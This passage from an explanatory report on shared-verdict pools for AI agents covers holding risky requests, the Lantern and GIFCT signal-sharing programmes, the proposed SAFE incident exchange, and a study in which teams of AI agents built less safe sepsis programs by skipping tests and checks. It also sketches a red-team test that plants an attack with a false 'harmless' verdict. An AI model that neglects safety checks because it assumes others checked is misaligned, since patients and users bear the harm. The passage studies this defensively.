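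Under this table, the consultancy's verdict prevails in the original conflict over adding outsiders, because the harm would mostly stay within the consultancy. If other sites had reported the particular account, the agent would hold the request.

Some actions can be only partly undone. The consultancy can remove an impostor from a channel, but it can't make the impostor forget the messages. To avoid this, the agent could create an empty channel for the new client and add the old messages after the call. Many actions have a similar reversible version, such as drafting an email instead of sending it, or granting read-only access instead of full access.

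Holding requests is useful only if somebody has time to review them. If ten consultancies each receive 50 invitations a day and a review takes five minutes, reviewing all of them would take about 42 hours of work a day. The narrower rule, which applies only when the instruction came from a document, would match about 0.15% of the invitations, or about five a week.

Each hold also needs a deadline and a default. For the client, the default might be to add nobody until the project manager replies. For the stolen administrator account, the default should be suspension, because an administrator suspended by mistake can regain access in minutes.

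### Arrangements already in use

The largest signal-sharing programmes leave the decision to their members. Lantern, which the Tech Coalition runs to fight the sexual exploitation of children online, lets companies share "signals" such as suspicious accounts, web addresses and fingerprints of known images. A company that receives a signal investigates it and acts under its own policies. According to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* page, the programme has 35 participating companies and does not automate enforcement. Banks and payment companies can receive signals but not send them.

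From 2023 to 2025, Lantern's members shared 2,047,982 signals and took 353,806 enforcement actions. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* lists action against 102,082 accounts, 135,077 web addresses and 7,048 pieces of content, or about 244,000 in all. The total fell to about 77,000 in 2025, although members shared nearly a million signals that year, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*. These totals don't show whether members rejected more signals, found fewer that concerned their own users or had too little time to investigate. To find out, a pool would need each member to report how many signals it checked and why it took no action on some of them.

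The organisation BSR assessed Lantern's effects on human rights when Lantern had ten participants. BSR says members are expected to review signals manually and establish a breach of their own policies before acting. It recommended a process for checking signal quality, with feedback to the Tech Coalition.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) has a similar arrangement for terrorist material. Its members share hashes, which are numerical fingerprints of images, videos and other files. Some hashes match only identical files, while others also match similar ones. GIFCT doesn't tell members how to use the hashes or what to remove, and members can record that they disagree with a label or think an item doesn't belong in the database. At the end of 2024, the forum had 33 members and the database held 408,000 distinct items (GIFCT, 2025). Seven companies, including Anthropic, joined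 in 2025. GIFCT's director put membership at nearly 40 in the forum's review of that year, *2025* (2025).

Both programmes deal mainly with single objects, for which pooled evidence is strongest. They still leave room for local judgment, which makes sense because members have different policies and legal duties, and the same video might be propaganda on one platform and part of a news report on another. However, local review slows removal, since harmful material stays up at each company until that company has completed its own review. This approach suits harms that each platform can stop on its own service, but it would be risky for a secret that any one member could reveal.

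AI developers have likewise shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols with one another, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*.

On August 4, 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published a request for comments on a broader draft scheme for AI incidents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares the plan to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. Participants would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would notify affected organisations and look for recurring failures. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that the framework would require participants to disclose certain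 mishaps and keep detailed records.

SAFE focuses on learning rather than enforcement, but it might also publish machine-readable detection rules and policies. If agents applied those automatically, SAFE would have to decide what happens when a member's own judgment differs, a question that Lantern and GIFCT avoid and that the announcement leaves open. Near misses would be especially useful for answering it. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the security executive Jacob Krell, who expects them to be the most valuable reports because an agent that tests a boundary and fails normally never makes the news. An override that nearly led to harm normally wouldn't make the news either.

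### Who is responsible for resolving a conflict

A rule about which verdict prevails can still fail if every agent assumes another is checking. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found it in teams of AI agents that were all trying to cooperate.

In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders running the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times for each of five Claude models.

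Teams of agents built less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

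Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. In teams, agents were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would miss patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. They explained the results much less clearly in the news task, where only Opus 4.7 showed a consistent link.

Many obvious remedies did not work reliably. Peer review did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did making every coder personally responsible for safety or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The next table shows how much each of four changes raised the share of sepsis cases caught compared with an ordinary team, averaged across the models.

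| Change | Improvement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| Written safety specification | 15 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26 |
| Both the specification and the lead | 32 |
| For comparison, a single agent instead of a team | 24 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change anyone's files. The specification, by contrast, barely affected how often agents tested the program or noticed problems, but seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious. Using both was also the most reliable option in the news task, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

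These teams were each building one product together, and all the models came from one company. Deployments in a pool do separate jobs for separate customers. The findings carry over if a deployment that receives a shared verdict checks less carefully because it expects the pool to have checked already. A designer can test this by planting an attack, sending some deployments a false "harmless" verdict about it, and comparing how often deployments investigate it with and without the verdict.

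If they do check less, telling all 100 deployments to watch for bad rules probably won't be enough. Whoever runs the pool should assign each conflict to a named reviewer who can see the evidence from both sides and has the authority to narrow or suspend the shared rule. A reviewer who can only pass complaints on, like the coders who had to report to their manager, may not help much.
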